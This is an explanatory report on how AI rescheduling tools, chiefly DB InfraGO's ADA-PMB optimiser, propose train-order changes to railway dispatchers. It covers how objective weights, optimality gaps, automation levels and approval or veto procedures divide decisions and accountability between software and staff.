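# Human-AI joint decision-making in railway control: who proposes, who decides and who is accountable

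## Who decides what in a railway control centre today?

Railway traffic control keeps trains moving in a sensible order over shared tracks. Control centre staff watch the trains on their lines, compare them with the timetable and, after a delay or disruption, change their order, tracks, routes or times, which is called rescheduling. Dispatchers, who regulate traffic over a line or an area, have long done this from experience. Software can now propose such changes to the dispatcher, but a proposal has no effect until somebody takes a further step, usually by accepting it. This arrangement is called human-AI joint decision-making in railway control.

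Even without the software, a decision about one late train involves at least two organisations. An infrastructure manager runs the tracks and controls the traffic on them, and train operators pay to run their trains there. In Germany the main infrastructure manager is DB InfraGO, part of the state-owned Deutsche Bahn (DB). Hebbe (2024), in *Disposition aus Betriebszentralen der DB InfraGO Fahrweg*, reports that it had 453 customers in 2022, 17 of which belonged to DB. DB InfraGO must not favour those 17 over the others.

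### One late train

In a hypothetical German case, an express is eight minutes late as it nears a junction. Beyond the junction, it shares a track with a slower regional train that is on time. Unless the plan for one of them changes, both trains will need the same stretch of track at the same minute.

The delay shows up first in the traffic management system, the software a control centre uses to monitor, forecast and re-plan traffic. It receives the trains' positions and compares them with the timetable. Under DB InfraGO's current rules for working with train operators, the *Korrektur zum Aktualisierungsschreiben der Bekanntgabe 14 zum Handbuch 42002* (2026), signallers also pass first reports to the dispatcher, and the operators' control rooms must report anything on their side that could hold up traffic.

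The next step is to forecast conflicts. A diagram of time against distance shows each train as a line, and two lines that meet on the same track mean a conflict. Zieger and Richta (2025) write in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* that the existing systems can find such conflicts automatically, but that the solutions have come from human experience. A year earlier, in *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn*, Richta and Deutsch (2024) listed the lack of systematic help with conflict detection as one of the dispatchers' problems. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps detection existed but helped little when there were many conflicts. The equipment has since changed. Soland (2025) reports in *DB InfraGo completes IT system migration* that DB InfraGO replaced several decentralised tools with one nationwide system in July 2025.

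The dispatcher then chooses the order of the two trains, within limits set by DB InfraGO's rules. Urgent breakdown trains go first, then long-distance passenger trains in the top priority class, then freight trains in the top class. Freight trains in the second class go ahead of ordinary freight. All other trains rank equally, and among equals the faster one usually goes first. A train running early should not delay another. So if the late express belongs to the top class, it goes first. It loses that priority if it arrives in a condition that makes it slower than planned, and is then ranked only by its speed.

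Staff still have room for judgement, because "as a rule" legally means here that they may depart from a principle in a justified case after weighing the interests of those involved. The network coordinator, who leads the shift and makes the final decision in difficult conflicts, must decide any departure from the ranking. While the planned service remains workable, dispatchers try to bring every train back to its timetable. Once it is no longer workable, they try to get the most out of the remaining tracks and restore normal working quickly. Before any delay occurs, train operators can agree in writing how the control centre should order their trains at a particular junction, and DB InfraGO prepares plans for typical disruptions on busy lines.

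Under DB InfraGO's rules, dispatchers have no access to the route-setting equipment, so signallers carry out their decisions. Each signaller sets routes and signals in a defined area and has the direct safety duties there. The dispatcher may give the signaller instructions but may not interfere with those duties. According to Zieger and Richta, the two communicate mostly by telephone, which takes time for every change. Hebbe reports that the Berlin long-distance control centre handles up to 4,000 trains a day on 4,630 kilometres of line, with ten dispatching desks and 53 signallers' desks staffed round the clock. On some stretches, no dispatcher is watching and the signaller applies the same ordering rules alone. On others, software requests the routine routes and the signaller supervises.

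Meanwhile, the express operator's control room may need the driver for another train and the carriages back in an hour. According to Hebbe, the operator is responsible for vehicles, drivers, replacement services and onboard information. If it wants a connecting train to wait for the late passengers, it must ask the control centre, which can refuse. DB InfraGO's staff try to agree measures with the operators but keep the final say. They decide with partial knowledge because the operators hold most of the data on crews and vehicles, so an order of trains that looks good on the track diagram can leave a train without a driver two hours later.

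### What the interlocking prevents, and when staff work without it

The interlocking is the safety system between the signaller's controls and the equipment on the ground, and it prevents conflicting routes. A signal stays red unless the points (the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another) are set correctly and no other route cuts across the one requested. The same checks apply whether a person or a program asked for the route.

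A poor rescheduling decision therefore normally delays trains by minutes. If the dispatcher sends the regional train first, the express has to follow slowly and loses more time, but the signals keep the two apart. Delays can still harm passengers, who can spend hours in a train that has stopped between stations, in heat or in the dark. Hebbe advises dispatchers to prevent this in the first chaotic phase of a disruption, and DB InfraGO's rules put freeing stranded passengers ahead of restarting traffic.

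The more serious exceptions arise when staff have to move trains although a signal will not clear, either because equipment has failed or because no signalled route exists for the movement. Railway staff call this degraded operation. The signaller can then authorise a driver to pass the red signal. In Britain, this procedure has its own Rule Book module, *Passing a signal at danger or an end of authority (EoA)*, published by RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body. In Germany, only the signaller may take such safety-critical substitute actions, and the 2016 head-on collision at Bad Aibling followed the misuse of one.

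An accident at Redcar in the north of England involved both layers. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that a signaller had opened a level crossing to road traffic after one train and then forgotten about it (RAIB, 2025). When the signaller tried to set the route for the next train, the interlocking detected the open crossing and held the signal at red. The signaller authorised the train to pass the signal, and the train hit a car. The interlocking had protected the crossing until the signaller bypassed it, using an authority that comes with the job. A signal that stays red can look much the same whether a component has failed or a crossing is open.

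RAIB's *Passenger train derailment at Penryn, 28 January 2019* describes a signaller who could not clear a signal and authorised the driver by radio to pass it. The points beyond it were in the wrong position. In *Passenger train derailment at Bognor Regis station, West Sussex, 22 October 2020* (2020), RAIB warned signallers that they may not be able to rely on the interlocking's usual protection in degraded operation and should first check every other indication they have. Written rules can also be incomplete. RAIB (2026) observed that the Rule Book did not cover the particular movement against the normal direction of travel at Denbigh Hall South Junction, so the signaller broke the rules without meaning to.

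The safety layer can also fail by itself. RSSB reports that at Dalwhinnie in Scotland in 2021, the signaller had checked the points and received the correct indications. But a wiring error from a repair nine months earlier let the signal clear when it should not have, and a test train derailed.

It is difficult to say how often German signallers act outside the protection. DB InfraGO (2026) reports 48,295 orders from signallers to drivers for April 2026, apparently the month's total, but that figure also includes orders about speed restrictions.

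None of these accidents began with a dispatcher's choice of train order, but a rescheduling decision can still make such an accident more likely. One measure Hebbe lists for disruptions is to run trains on the track normally used in the opposite direction. Where the signals do not provide for that, the signaller must authorise each train manually, and a plan that saves ten minutes may require several such authorisations.

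### What "AI" covers

If ten trains approach the junction instead of two, they can pass it in 3,628,800 different orders, without counting alternative tracks. Four kinds of method for finding a good order are called AI in this field.

Mathematical optimisation turns the possible orders, routes and times into variables, and the limits on them into equations and inequalities. A program then searches for the combination with the least delay, usually weighted by the trains' priority. It can also calculate how far its best plan might be from the best possible one. Heuristics are rules of thumb, such as sorting the conflicts (by time, for instance), settling them pair by pair and then dealing with any new conflicts this creates. They are quick, but the quality of the result is hard to measure. Machine learning derives a rule from records of earlier traffic. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine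 learning, lets a program try actions in a simulated railway and strengthens its tendency to choose those that score well.

DB uses both ends of this range. DB InfraGO is piloting ADA-PMB, an assistant for its dispatchers that is based on optimisation. Richta and Deutsch compare it with KI Dispo, a tool for the train operators' dispatchers that combines reinforcement learning with simulation. Zieger and Richta write that DB InfraGO chose optimisation because an infrastructure manager has to show that it treats all train operators alike, and it is hard to explain why a learned system arrived at a particular solution or to prove that the solution is the best one. They are defending their own product, but the argument is sound within limits, and a train operator managing its own fleet has no such duty towards its competitors. However, a proof that a plan minimises weighted delay is not the same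 as a reason that a dispatcher can understand within half a minute.

The label "AI" needs some care, because it can cover optimisers as well as systems that learn from data. Richta (2025) presents ADA-PMB as a "mix of AI methods", using the definition of AI in an annex to the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, not the one in the Act as adopted. Machine learning mainly speeds up ADA-PMB's optimiser. In Britain, the train operator Avanti West Coast is trying out a program that recommends new timetables during disruption. Global Railway Review files its article *Rail Timetable optimisation for Better Service* under AI, although the operator's managing director acknowledges that timetable optimisation is nothing new. The distinction matters in practice because people specify what an optimiser counts as a good result and how much weight it gives each train's delay, so one can ask who chose those weights,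 whereas a learned system's priorities come partly from its training data.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

In a slight variation of the invented case, the dispatcher sends a freight train ahead of the express, the freight locomotive breaks down on the shared track, and the express passengers arrive 70 minutes late. "Responsible" has at least four meanings when we ask who is responsible for this delay.

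Causing an outcome means contributing to it, which does not in itself imply fault. The dispatcher's choice and the broken locomotive both caused the delay, because the express would have got through if the dispatcher had chosen differently or the locomotive had not broken down.

A duty in a role is what a person's post requires them to do. The dispatcher had to apply the ordering rules, the signaller had to set a safe route, and the freight operator had to supply a working locomotive. The dispatcher may have applied the rules perfectly and still caused the delay.

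Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who is entitled to ask and to impose consequences. The dispatcher answers to the network coordinator, and DB InfraGO to the operator of the express. This requires procedures and records. Hebbe reports that in 2010 DB had no defined process for monitoring the quality of dispatching. It made spot checks, but each control centre used its own criteria and the records were incomplete. A standard procedure followed, partly so that others could reconstruct how dispatchers had worked.

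Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. Under European passenger-rights law, the operator of the express generally owes its passengers part of the fare after a delay of an hour or more, even though here it neither caused the delay nor neglected a duty.

If software had proposed the order, it would be one of the causes. But it holds no post, nobody can question it about the proposal, and it has no money to pay compensation.

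### Job titles, and the terms used from here on

Britain divides the work differently from Germany. Network Rail manages most of the infrastructure, and its signallers work in places ranging from manual lever boxes, often with one person on duty, to large computer-based centres. Skills England, the government's skills agency, describes a group of control jobs, including signaller, whose holders have complete autonomy over safety and performance in their area during normal working. Some decisions move up to a manager or specialist when they involve the needs of the whole network. Regulating traffic and protecting it are therefore less separate than in Germany. As in Germany, though, responsibilities are split between companies. RAIB's *Operational incident following signal passed at danger, Bethnal Green, 8 April 2018* describes a train that had stopped after passing a red signal. Nine minutes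 after the signaller first called the driver, the train operator's controller told his counterpart at Network Rail that he could not yet pass on permission to move it.

American freight railways mostly own the tracks they run on, so one company usually fills both roles. The Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade body, describes the dispatcher's work in *Freight Rail Dispatching Technology & Network Management*. An American dispatcher often looks after hundreds of miles of line, manages train movements, coordinates with others over crews and locomotives, and lets maintenance staff onto the track. In Berlin, closing a track is the signaller's job. Software already suggests routes and train orders to American dispatchers, and a separate system on the locomotive, Positive Train Control, can stop a train to prevent certain accidents caused by human error. AAR repeatedly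 stresses dispatchers' skill and judgement, which it has an interest in doing, but gives no figures on how often they follow the software.

From here on, this report uses the terms below regardless of a person's local job title. "AI" refers to all four kinds of method, and the specific method is named where it matters.

| Term | Meaning | Germany | Britain | United States (freight) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
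| Dispatcher | regulates traffic over a line or area by deciding train order, routes and waiting times | *Zugdisponent*, *Zugkoordinator* | train running controller; in part the signaller | dispatcher |
| Signaller | sets routes and signals in a defined area, with the direct safety duties there | *Fahrdienstleiter* ("signal setter" in DB's English papers) | signaller | no separate post in AAR's description |
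| Infrastructure manager | runs the tracks and controls the traffic on them | DB InfraGO | Network Rail | usually the freight railway itself |
| Train operator | runs trains and manages their crews and vehicles | for example DB Regio | for example Avanti West Coast | usually the same freight railway |

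## How does an AI system arrive at a proposal?

ADA-PMB, the assistant that DB InfraGO is piloting for its dispatchers, calculates a plan for every train in its area and shows the dispatcher where that plan requires a change. According to Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB*, it produces new recommendations every minute. How the calculation works affects who decides, because the people who set it up determine part of the outcome in advance.

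### From train positions to a proposal

The control centre's systems supply the data. Zieger and Richta list a detailed map of the tracks with every signal and stopping place, any closures, the timetable, the trains' latest positions and the routes that the interlocking has already set. ADA-PMB takes a snapshot of all this and cuts it down to the area and period it has to plan. Looking 20 minutes ahead is often enough, because too much can change after that. Single-track lines need longer if the stations where trains can pass each other are far apart.

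The program then lists the possible routes for each train and works out which exclude each other. It also draws up speed profiles, the different ways a train could brake, stop and accelerate along a route. In the model, a train must be able to stop at every main signal and start again from there. In a deliberately small example from Zieger and Richta, this requirement alone produces ten profiles for one stretch of track between two signals.

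To speed up the search, the program gives its optimiser hints about where a good plan probably lies. Most of the previous run's plan usually still fits, and simple rules select the parts to reuse. For trains whose old plan no longer helps, a machine-learning model predicts a speed profile. DB InfraGO trained it on past traffic situations and the plans the optimiser found for them. Richta puts the performance gain at up to about 10%. DB InfraGO also tested a model that predicts whether two trains should swap places, but it brought no significant improvement and is not in use.

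The optimiser is commercial software from Gurobi, and it does not have to follow the hints. It chooses a route and a speed profile for every train, and an order for every shared section, to minimise the total delay at the trains' customer stops, with allowance for their priority. Zieger and Richta limit its computing time to 60 seconds. Richta's target for the S-Bahn (urban and suburban rail) is under 30 seconds. If the optimiser cannot prove within the time limit that its plan is within 10% of the best possible one, the system does not pass the result on.

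By now the snapshot is out of date, so the program compares the plan with the trains' current positions and routes, and keeps to the planned speeds and times as far as the new situation permits. It then turns the result into proposals, such as letting one train overtake another, changing which train goes first where two lines merge, or moving a train to a different track. A window beside the main control system shows the trains, the place and the time left to act. Dispatchers can follow a proposal or not, and can rate it anonymously with a thumbs up or down.

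One run cannot cover the whole network, because the models usually grow faster than the area they describe. DB InfraGO therefore divides the network and passes results between neighbouring areas. If a fast train is going to overtake a slow one in the first area, the calculation for the second can account for the new order when planning a crossing with an oncoming train. But results are passed only in the direction of travel, so congestion in the second area does not lead the program to hold a train back in the first. Zieger and Richta acknowledge that the combined plan may not be the best overall.

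### The pilots so far

Zieger and Richta describe six active installations without naming the places. Their daily train numbers match the pilots in Richta's slides closely enough to identify them:

| Pilot area | Trains per day | Traffic | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berlin S-Bahn, east–west lines and eastern ring | 1,800 | urban | 2020, extended May 2024 |
| Frankfurt–Hanau | 500 | mixed, with freight | November 2022 |
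| Stuttgart–Plochingen | 950 | mixed, with freight | April 2023 |
| Frankfurt–Riedstadt-Goddelau | 2,200 | mixed, with freight | July 2023 |
| Munich S-Bahn, central section | 900 | urban | October 2023 |
| Munich S-Bahn, outer branches S1 and S4 | 500 | mixed, with freight | February 2024 |

By September 2025, DB InfraGO had ended the Berlin pilot and extended ADA-PMB to three more lines: Löhne–Bad Bentheim, Munich–Lindau and the Kinzig valley line east of Frankfurt. On parts of the Lindau line, no dispatcher watches the traffic and signallers use ADA-PMB themselves. Trackopedia lists four regions for 2026: the Frankfurt area, Munich–Lindau, Stuttgart–Plochingen and lines in North Rhine-Westphalia. DB InfraGO plans to build the tool into dispatchers' normal workstations by the end of 2027 and to add more regions that year. Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to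 support train dispatchers* also gives 2027 as the target for a fully digital workflow.

DB InfraGO has measured the effect of software proposals around Frankfurt about which train should go first where lines merge. According to Richta, staff followed 7,183 of these and did not follow 3,048. Trains that ran as proposed improved their position against the timetable by about 100 seconds on average, though the effect varied widely from place to place. But staff did not choose at random which proposals to follow. They may have followed them more often when traffic was easy to manage, in which case some of the 100 seconds would have been gained without the software.

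### Whose minutes count

In its simplest form, a program of this kind looks for the plan with the lowest value of

*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *d* is each train's delay in minutes, and *w* is the weight given to each minute of that delay. Naldini, Oddi and colleagues (2026) minimise a weighted sum of this form in *Self-organizing railway traffic management*. Zieger and Richta do not print ADA-PMB's formula or its weights, but a total delay that takes account of priority is much the same measure.

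To illustrate the display, they use a train numbered 1234 that is on time and a faster train, 567, that is three minutes late. Suppose that 567 is stuck behind 1234 and that the dispatcher can either keep the order or let 567 overtake at the next station. The delays that follow are invented:

| | Delay of 1234 | Delay of 567 | Total, equal weights | Total, double weight on 1234 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
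| Keep the order | 0 min | 9 min | 9 | 9 |
| 567 overtakes | 4 min | 3 min | 7 | 11 |

With equal weights, overtaking has the lower total, 7 against 9, so the program proposes it. If a minute's delay to the slow train, 1234, counts double, the total for overtaking rises to 11 and the program proposes keeping the order. The two options tie when the weight on 1234 is 1.5. Only the weights differ between these cases, so whoever set them has made part of this decision, possibly years before and without either train in mind.

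The choice of what to count matters just as much. Richta and Deutsch write that ADA-PMB aims at punctuality across the network, whereas KI Dispo, the tool for the train operators' dispatchers, aims at punctuality for passengers. If 1234 carries 600 commuters and 567 carries 200 people, keeping the order causes 1,800 passenger-minutes of delay and overtaking causes 3,000. Two well-designed tools could therefore recommend opposite orders for the same trains. If a railway counted only trains more than five minutes late, overtaking would be the better choice whatever the weights, because it would leave neither train that late.

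DB InfraGO's ordering rules complicate this because they rank trains, while a weighted sum trades their delays off. If an express has a weight of 3 and ordinary trains have a weight of 1, a three-minute delay to the express counts as 9, and one-minute delays to ten ordinary trains count as 10. The sum would favour the ordinary trains, although the ranking would normally put the express first. *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb* (Richta, 2025) states that ADA-PMB's proposals comply with the rules, but neither that article nor Zieger and Richta's paper explains how the ranking is converted into weights or constraints. Someone had to choose how to convert it, and a dispatcher cannot see that choice in the proposal window.

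### What the 10% limit proves

While it searches, the optimiser keeps two numbers: the total for the best plan it has found so far, and a bound, which is a total that no possible plan can beat.

To get a bound, the optimiser temporarily drops the requirement that every choice must be a yes or a no. It can then treat train 567 as going half ahead of train 1234 and half behind. This is useless as a plan, but removing a restriction can only lower the best possible total or leave it unchanged, so no real plan can have a total below the bound. The optimiser then splits the problem into cases, such as 567 first and 1234 first, and calculates a bound for each. If it already has a plan with a total of 100 and the bound for one case is 105, it can drop that case without checking the plans inside it. As this search, called branch and bound, continues, the overall bound rises and the best plan found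 improves.

If the best plan so far has a total of 100 weighted minutes and the bound is 92, the gap is (100 − 92) / 100, or 8%. ADA-PMB can use this plan, because even a perfect one would save at most 8 weighted minutes. With a bound of 85, the gap would be 15% and the program would hold the plan back. The plan might still be the best possible if the optimiser ran out of time to prove it, so the dispatcher cannot take a missing proposal to mean that nothing can be improved. Zieger and Richta give a typical target of at least 90% of peak-time runs reaching a 10% gap, so up to one in ten of those runs could miss it.

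Several different plans can also meet the limit. With a bound of 92, totals of 95 and 100 both meet it, but the first plan may delay one company's train and the second a competitor's. Which plan the optimiser finds before time runs out can depend on where it started searching, and therefore on the hints.

### Does equal treatment rule out learned systems?

DB InfraGO, which must treat all train operators equally, preferred optimisation to a learned black box partly because it can prove how good an optimised plan is. According to Richta's 2025 article, an optimiser's objective and constraints are also explicit, so DB InfraGO was able to show the Federal Network Agency, the German rail regulator, how ADA-PMB works. The agency's job includes checking that the tool is neutral.

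A proof of optimality shows that the search found the best plan for the given objective, but not that the objective is fair. If DB InfraGO doubled the weight of every train belonging to one operator, the optimiser would find the best plan for that objective and prove it just as rigorously. The regulator can guard against such favouritism because the weights are disclosed and it can read them.

Reading the weights may not reveal that a system regularly delays one operator more than others. In the invented example the weights are equal, yet the operator of 1234 loses four minutes although its train was on time. If a late express comes up behind a punctual regional train at that station every evening, the same company loses time every evening. To discover this, someone has to compare each operator's total delays over several months. The same check would work for a learned system whose reasoning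 can't be inspected, because it needs only the results, but a regulator could check much less before such a system went into service.

ADA-PMB also involves some learning, since hints from its machine-learning model can influence which of several acceptable plans it produces. This influence is limited because every plan must still satisfy the constraints and the 10% limit. This is probably a sensible compromise, but "optimisation instead of learning" is too simple a description of ADA-PMB.

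Naldini and colleagues question whether the infrastructure manager should set the weights. Train operators may not want to reveal what a delay costs them, because competitors could work out their passenger numbers. A central dispatcher then has little choice but to minimise unweighted delay. Naldini and colleagues designed an alternative in which each train has its own software, which draws up several plans for that train and its neighbours. The software uses its own weights, and might count its train's delay ten times as heavily as the others'. The programs exchange these plans, check which are compatible and agree on a set, which the control centre merges and repairs where necessary.

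In simulations of a busy line between Segrate and Ospitaletto in northern Italy, this produced less total delay than a leading central optimiser, mainly because it broke the problem into smaller parts. It would let operators express what matters to them without publishing their costs. But it would also give them a reason to exaggerate, and the control centre would need a way to detect this. Setting the weights would still be a policy decision, but more parties would make it.

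### Learning and negotiating in a simulated railway

Some control rooms already use reinforcement learning. DB Regio, Deutsche Bahn's regional passenger operator, for example, uses KI Dispo in Stuttgart and Munich, according to Richta's 2025 article. Much of the published research, however, uses Flatland, an open-source simulator in which trains move from cell to cell across a grid.

*Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) uses two neural networks to address a weakness in earlier Flatland programs, which used one learned policy for every decision. A train departs only once but needs steering throughout its journey, so a single policy gets little practice at deciding departures. In the paper's tests, fewer than 15% of the "forward" commands started a train. One of the two networks decides whether a waiting train should depart, based on how full the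 rail network is and how far the train's likely routes overlap with those of trains already running. The other decides whether a running train that reaches a switch should keep to its path, take another or stop. Both learned by imitating a search program that tried out possible futures, using examples only from trains that had reached their destinations.

The team ran 50 simulations at each of five traffic levels, from 7 trains to 80. With 7 or 10 trains, a conventional planning method got the most trains to their destinations. With 80, the new system got about half of them there, more than any of the four methods compared with it, and on average no more than four trains ended up permanently blocking each other. Most of the remaining trains never set off. Delays grew as traffic became denser.

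On a real railway it would be a disaster if only half the trains arrived, but the test was deliberately overcrowded. Two of the rival methods were designed for trains of different speeds and did worse here than in their original publications, so the comparison needs some caution. Every train in this test ran at the same speed, so the conflict between 1234 and 567 could not have occurred. The team also assumed that no crews or vehicles were missing, and treated delay as less important than getting trains to their destinations. The results are evidence that learning can help prevent gridlock, but they offer little evidence about a dispatcher's ordinary work, which is mostly deciding which of two trains to delay by a few minutes.

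*Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland* (Ließner, Renold and colleagues, 2026) describes a different Flatland method, which uses no learning. Trains reserve track a short time ahead. Fixed rules settle conflicting requests and always give the same answer in the same situation. The rules guarantee that no train has to give way indefinitely. Dispatchers can look up the reason for a local decision and adjust the rules' parameters within set limits, and the system records every change.

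In five test scenarios, all trains got through without deadlock. The comparison program failed in every one, but it was a stress-test baseline, so beating it proves little. In the four hard scenarios, a first-come, first-served rule for clashes cleared the traffic sooner than the more elaborate ranking and was just as reliable. The reservations and the guarantee against endless waiting apparently accounted for most of the performance. Adjusting that guarantee showed a steady trade-off between fairness and efficiency.

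The guarantee matters directly to the operator of train 1234. Minimising a weighted sum can make the same train give way repeatedly as long as the total falls, whereas a limit on waiting protects that train regardless of the total. It is still unknown whether dispatchers would benefit, because the method has run only in the simulator, without real signalling or timetable constraints, and without a user study. The experiments also did not isolate the effect of the adjustable parameters.

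### Explaining a proposal

In principle, a dispatcher could get a precise reason from an optimiser for why 567 should overtake, namely a total of 7 against 9. Staff could also fix the opposite order, run the calculation again and compare the totals. With 40 trains in the area, the answer is less satisfying, because the overtaking may help neither train and only free a platform that a third train needs ten minutes later. The only reason for it is then that the overall total is lower. ADA-PMB's current window does not show even the totals, but DB InfraGO intends the integrated version to show the effects of each change.

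Other methods can be explained in different ways. FP1 MOTIONAL's *Real Time Intelligence* (2026), a collection of posters from an EU-funded rail project, includes a prototype from the Austrian infrastructure manager ÖBB-Infrastruktur that uses search methods and heuristics. It resolved conflicts among up to 79 trains in under ten seconds. With a heuristic, developers can trace the steps that led to a change, even if they cannot easily tell how good the plan is. The negotiation method can show which reservation and rule settled a clash. This is easy to follow, but a clear rule can still produce a poor plan for the area as a whole.

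A learned policy offers the least explanation for its proposals. It calculates a preference for one action from a large number of trained parameters, and staff cannot read a reason from them. Staff can examine the input data and simulate what would happen next, which may be enough for many decisions. The Spanish supplier ENYSE is still testing a newer approach for depots and terminal stations, in which one large language model solves conflicts and a second challenges its solutions. ENYSE reports that the system answers in under a minute, and a person must confirm each answer. Language models can also give a reason in plain words, but that reason is not guaranteed to reflect how the plan was produced.

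### What the plans leave out

Even a fully explained plan covers only what is in the model. ADA-PMB handles conflicts between two trains that need the same track, deviations from the timetable and closed tracks. It does not handle conflicts between two journeys that need the same driver or vehicle, partly because DB InfraGO lacks the data. Mathematical models can represent such dependencies. Naldini and colleagues include trains that share vehicles, and a Siemens system presented on one of the project's posters can import links between crews, vehicles and trains. However, these links must first be supplied by the companies that hold the data, and those companies are competitors.

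Zieger and Richta do not list connections among their constraints either. In the invented example, the four minutes that train 1234 loses might make 40 people miss the last bus, but a sum of train delays would still count them as four minutes.

Local knowledge is harder to supply as data. If 1234 were a heavy freight train, for instance, a dispatcher might know that such trains struggle to restart on the wet gradient beyond the station. Stopping it there to let 567 pass would then cause a much longer delay than the four minutes in the plan. Zieger and Richta expect dispatchers and signallers to keep telephoning each other when one of them knows something about the place that the system does not. The Spanish company Indra has drawn a similar conclusion. Its software, which it tested with Estonian network data, resolves conflicts automatically when there are many of them, then returns the work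 to the dispatcher once traffic is stable, because experienced dispatchers have a wider range of solutions.

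## How can a decision be divided between an AI system and a human?

Indra's software and ADA-PMB are both AI for traffic control, but Indra's software resolves conflicts by itself in heavy traffic, while ADA-PMB leaves every change to staff.

The usual way of describing such divisions is a scale of ten levels of automation that comes from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied how operators on ships control mechanical arms on the seabed, where murky pictures and delayed signals make it helpful to leave some of the work to a computer. In the version of the scale that engineers usually quote, the computer gives no help at level one. On the next three levels it offers every option, then a few, then just one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it does so unless the person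 objects within a set time. From level seven the computer acts without waiting for the person, and the levels differ mainly in whether it informs anyone afterwards. At level ten it decides and acts with no human involvement.

Levels five and six could look almost identical on a dispatcher's screen, with the same trains and the same suggestion. But if the dispatcher is on the telephone and does not answer, a level-six system carries out the suggestion once the time for a veto runs out, whereas a level-five system waits for approval.

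### Four stages of one decision

A single number for the level of automation is too coarse for most real systems, because software may be very good at finding a problem but have no power to fix it. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation.

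In a hypothetical example, train 567 is stuck behind the slower train 1234. Software gathers almost all the information and does most of the analysis, up to detecting the conflict. A person or a program must then choose between keeping the order and letting 567 overtake. If 567 is to overtake, a signaller or a program requests a route into a side track for 1234 and holds 1234 there until 567 has passed.

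A program's authority need not match its sophistication. ADA-PMB gathers and analyses information automatically, shares the choice with the dispatcher and leaves the execution to people. Britain's automatic route setting, which is decades old, chooses by a much simpler method but carries out its choices itself.

The early stages also limit the later ones. If the forecast misses a conflict, the dispatcher never gets to choose how to resolve it, even in a control centre where every proposal needs approval. Critics of the ten-level scale also object that it assumes the person must lose whatever control the computer gains. A tool that lets a dispatcher try out an overtaking move before ordering it is a counterexample, because it automates more of the analysis and also gives the dispatcher more control over the choice.

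### Six arrangements for a control centre

In the simplest arrangement, the AI system makes a single proposal and the dispatcher accepts or rejects it, as with ADA-PMB. If the dispatcher accepts it, staff carry it out. If nobody responds, the proposal lapses and the trains keep their order, which in the example delays train 567 by nine minutes.

*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a concept from power grids called the "last time to decide", which is the deadline for an effect minus the time needed to produce it. Suppose train 1234 reaches the points for the side track at 10:12, the signaller must set its route two minutes earlier, and arranging this by telephone takes another two minutes. The last time to decide is then 10:08. If the proposal appears at 10:06, the dispatcher has two minutes to check it, after which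 the existing order stands by default.

The software can also show several plans, with the merits and drawbacks of each, and let the dispatcher pick one. Again, nothing changes until a person acts, and staff carry out the chosen plan. The dispatcher has more options, although the software still determines which plans appear.

In a third arrangement, the dispatcher makes the plan and the software checks it for problems. Mussi and colleagues include this in their account of joint decision-making on railways. A dispatcher might plan the overtaking and learn from the program that train 1234 would then block a platform that another train needs. The program can only warn, so the dispatcher can still go ahead. If no warning comes, the plan proceeds, but the dispatcher needs a way to tell whether the program found no problem or had not finished checking. This arrangement is also demanding in a busy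 hour, because dispatchers have to think of a plan before they get any help with it.

Execution unless vetoed, which ADA-PMB does not use, reverses the default. The program would request the route for 1234 at 10:10 unless the dispatcher had objected by then. The dispatcher would have the same right to refuse as in the telephone procedure, and two more minutes to use it. But a dispatcher busy with a broken-down train elsewhere would let the overtaking happen without having looked at it.

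A railway can also let software act alone within limits that people have set beforehand, and make it refer everything else to staff. If the limit is that no train may lose more than three minutes, the dispatcher decides on the overtaking, because train 1234 would lose four minutes. If the limit is five minutes, the software carries it out. Another obvious limit would be that the software must follow the ranking in DB InfraGO's ordering rules, since the network coordinator must decide any departure from it. Staff could still intervene, but if they do nothing, the person who set the limit has in effect approved the move.

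Under full automation, people supervise the system instead of individual decisions. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) outlines a railway system that changes trains' speeds, order, routes and platforms in real time. A person monitors it constantly, adjusts its configuration and notices when it needs retraining. The supervisor could change settings such as priority criteria and delay thresholds (Mussi and colleagues, 2025). If the supervisor does nothing, traffic continues as the software has planned it.

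The main safety argument for going this far, also from the 2025 article, is that rescheduling decisions cannot create a safety-critical situation because signalling is independent of them. The argument does not cover degraded operation.

Supervisors also need to find out in time when the software can't cope, especially if they haven't been following its individual decisions. The scoring in one competition for programs that run a simulated power grid rewarded them for alerting the human operator to problems they could not solve. A rescheduling system could be required to give similar alerts, although an alert would be of little use after the decision was due.

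### ADA-PMB: from a telephone call to two clicks

According to Zieger and Richta, a dispatcher currently reads an ADA-PMB proposal in the separate window, searches for the trains by number in the main control system and judges whether the proposal is reasonable. If it is, the dispatcher telephones the local signaller and passes on the instruction. Zieger and Richta call this procedure unsatisfactory and report that staff leave proposals unused as a result, especially when there are many conflicts, which is the situation DB InfraGO built the tool for.

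In the planned version, a warning symbol marks the conflict between trains 567 and 1234 in the main control system. The dispatcher clicks on it, sees the proposed overtaking and accepts or rejects it. If the dispatcher accepts, the proposal goes to the signaller, who can also accept or reject it. The dispatcher and signaller have to talk only if they disagree.

This gives two people a veto, but it also shifts the effort from accepting a proposal to rejecting one. Today, the dispatcher has to do a search and make a telephone call to accept a proposal, but can ignore one with no effort, so a busy dispatcher has a reason to leave the trains as they are. In the planned version, accepting takes a click, and a signaller who rejects what the dispatcher has accepted can expect a telephone call. More proposals, both good and bad, would probably get through.

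The change could also give the dispatcher more time to think. If two clicks that take half a minute replace the two-minute call, the deadline for deciding moves from 10:08 to 10:09:30. The dispatcher could spend the extra 90 seconds checking the proposal or dealing with another conflict.

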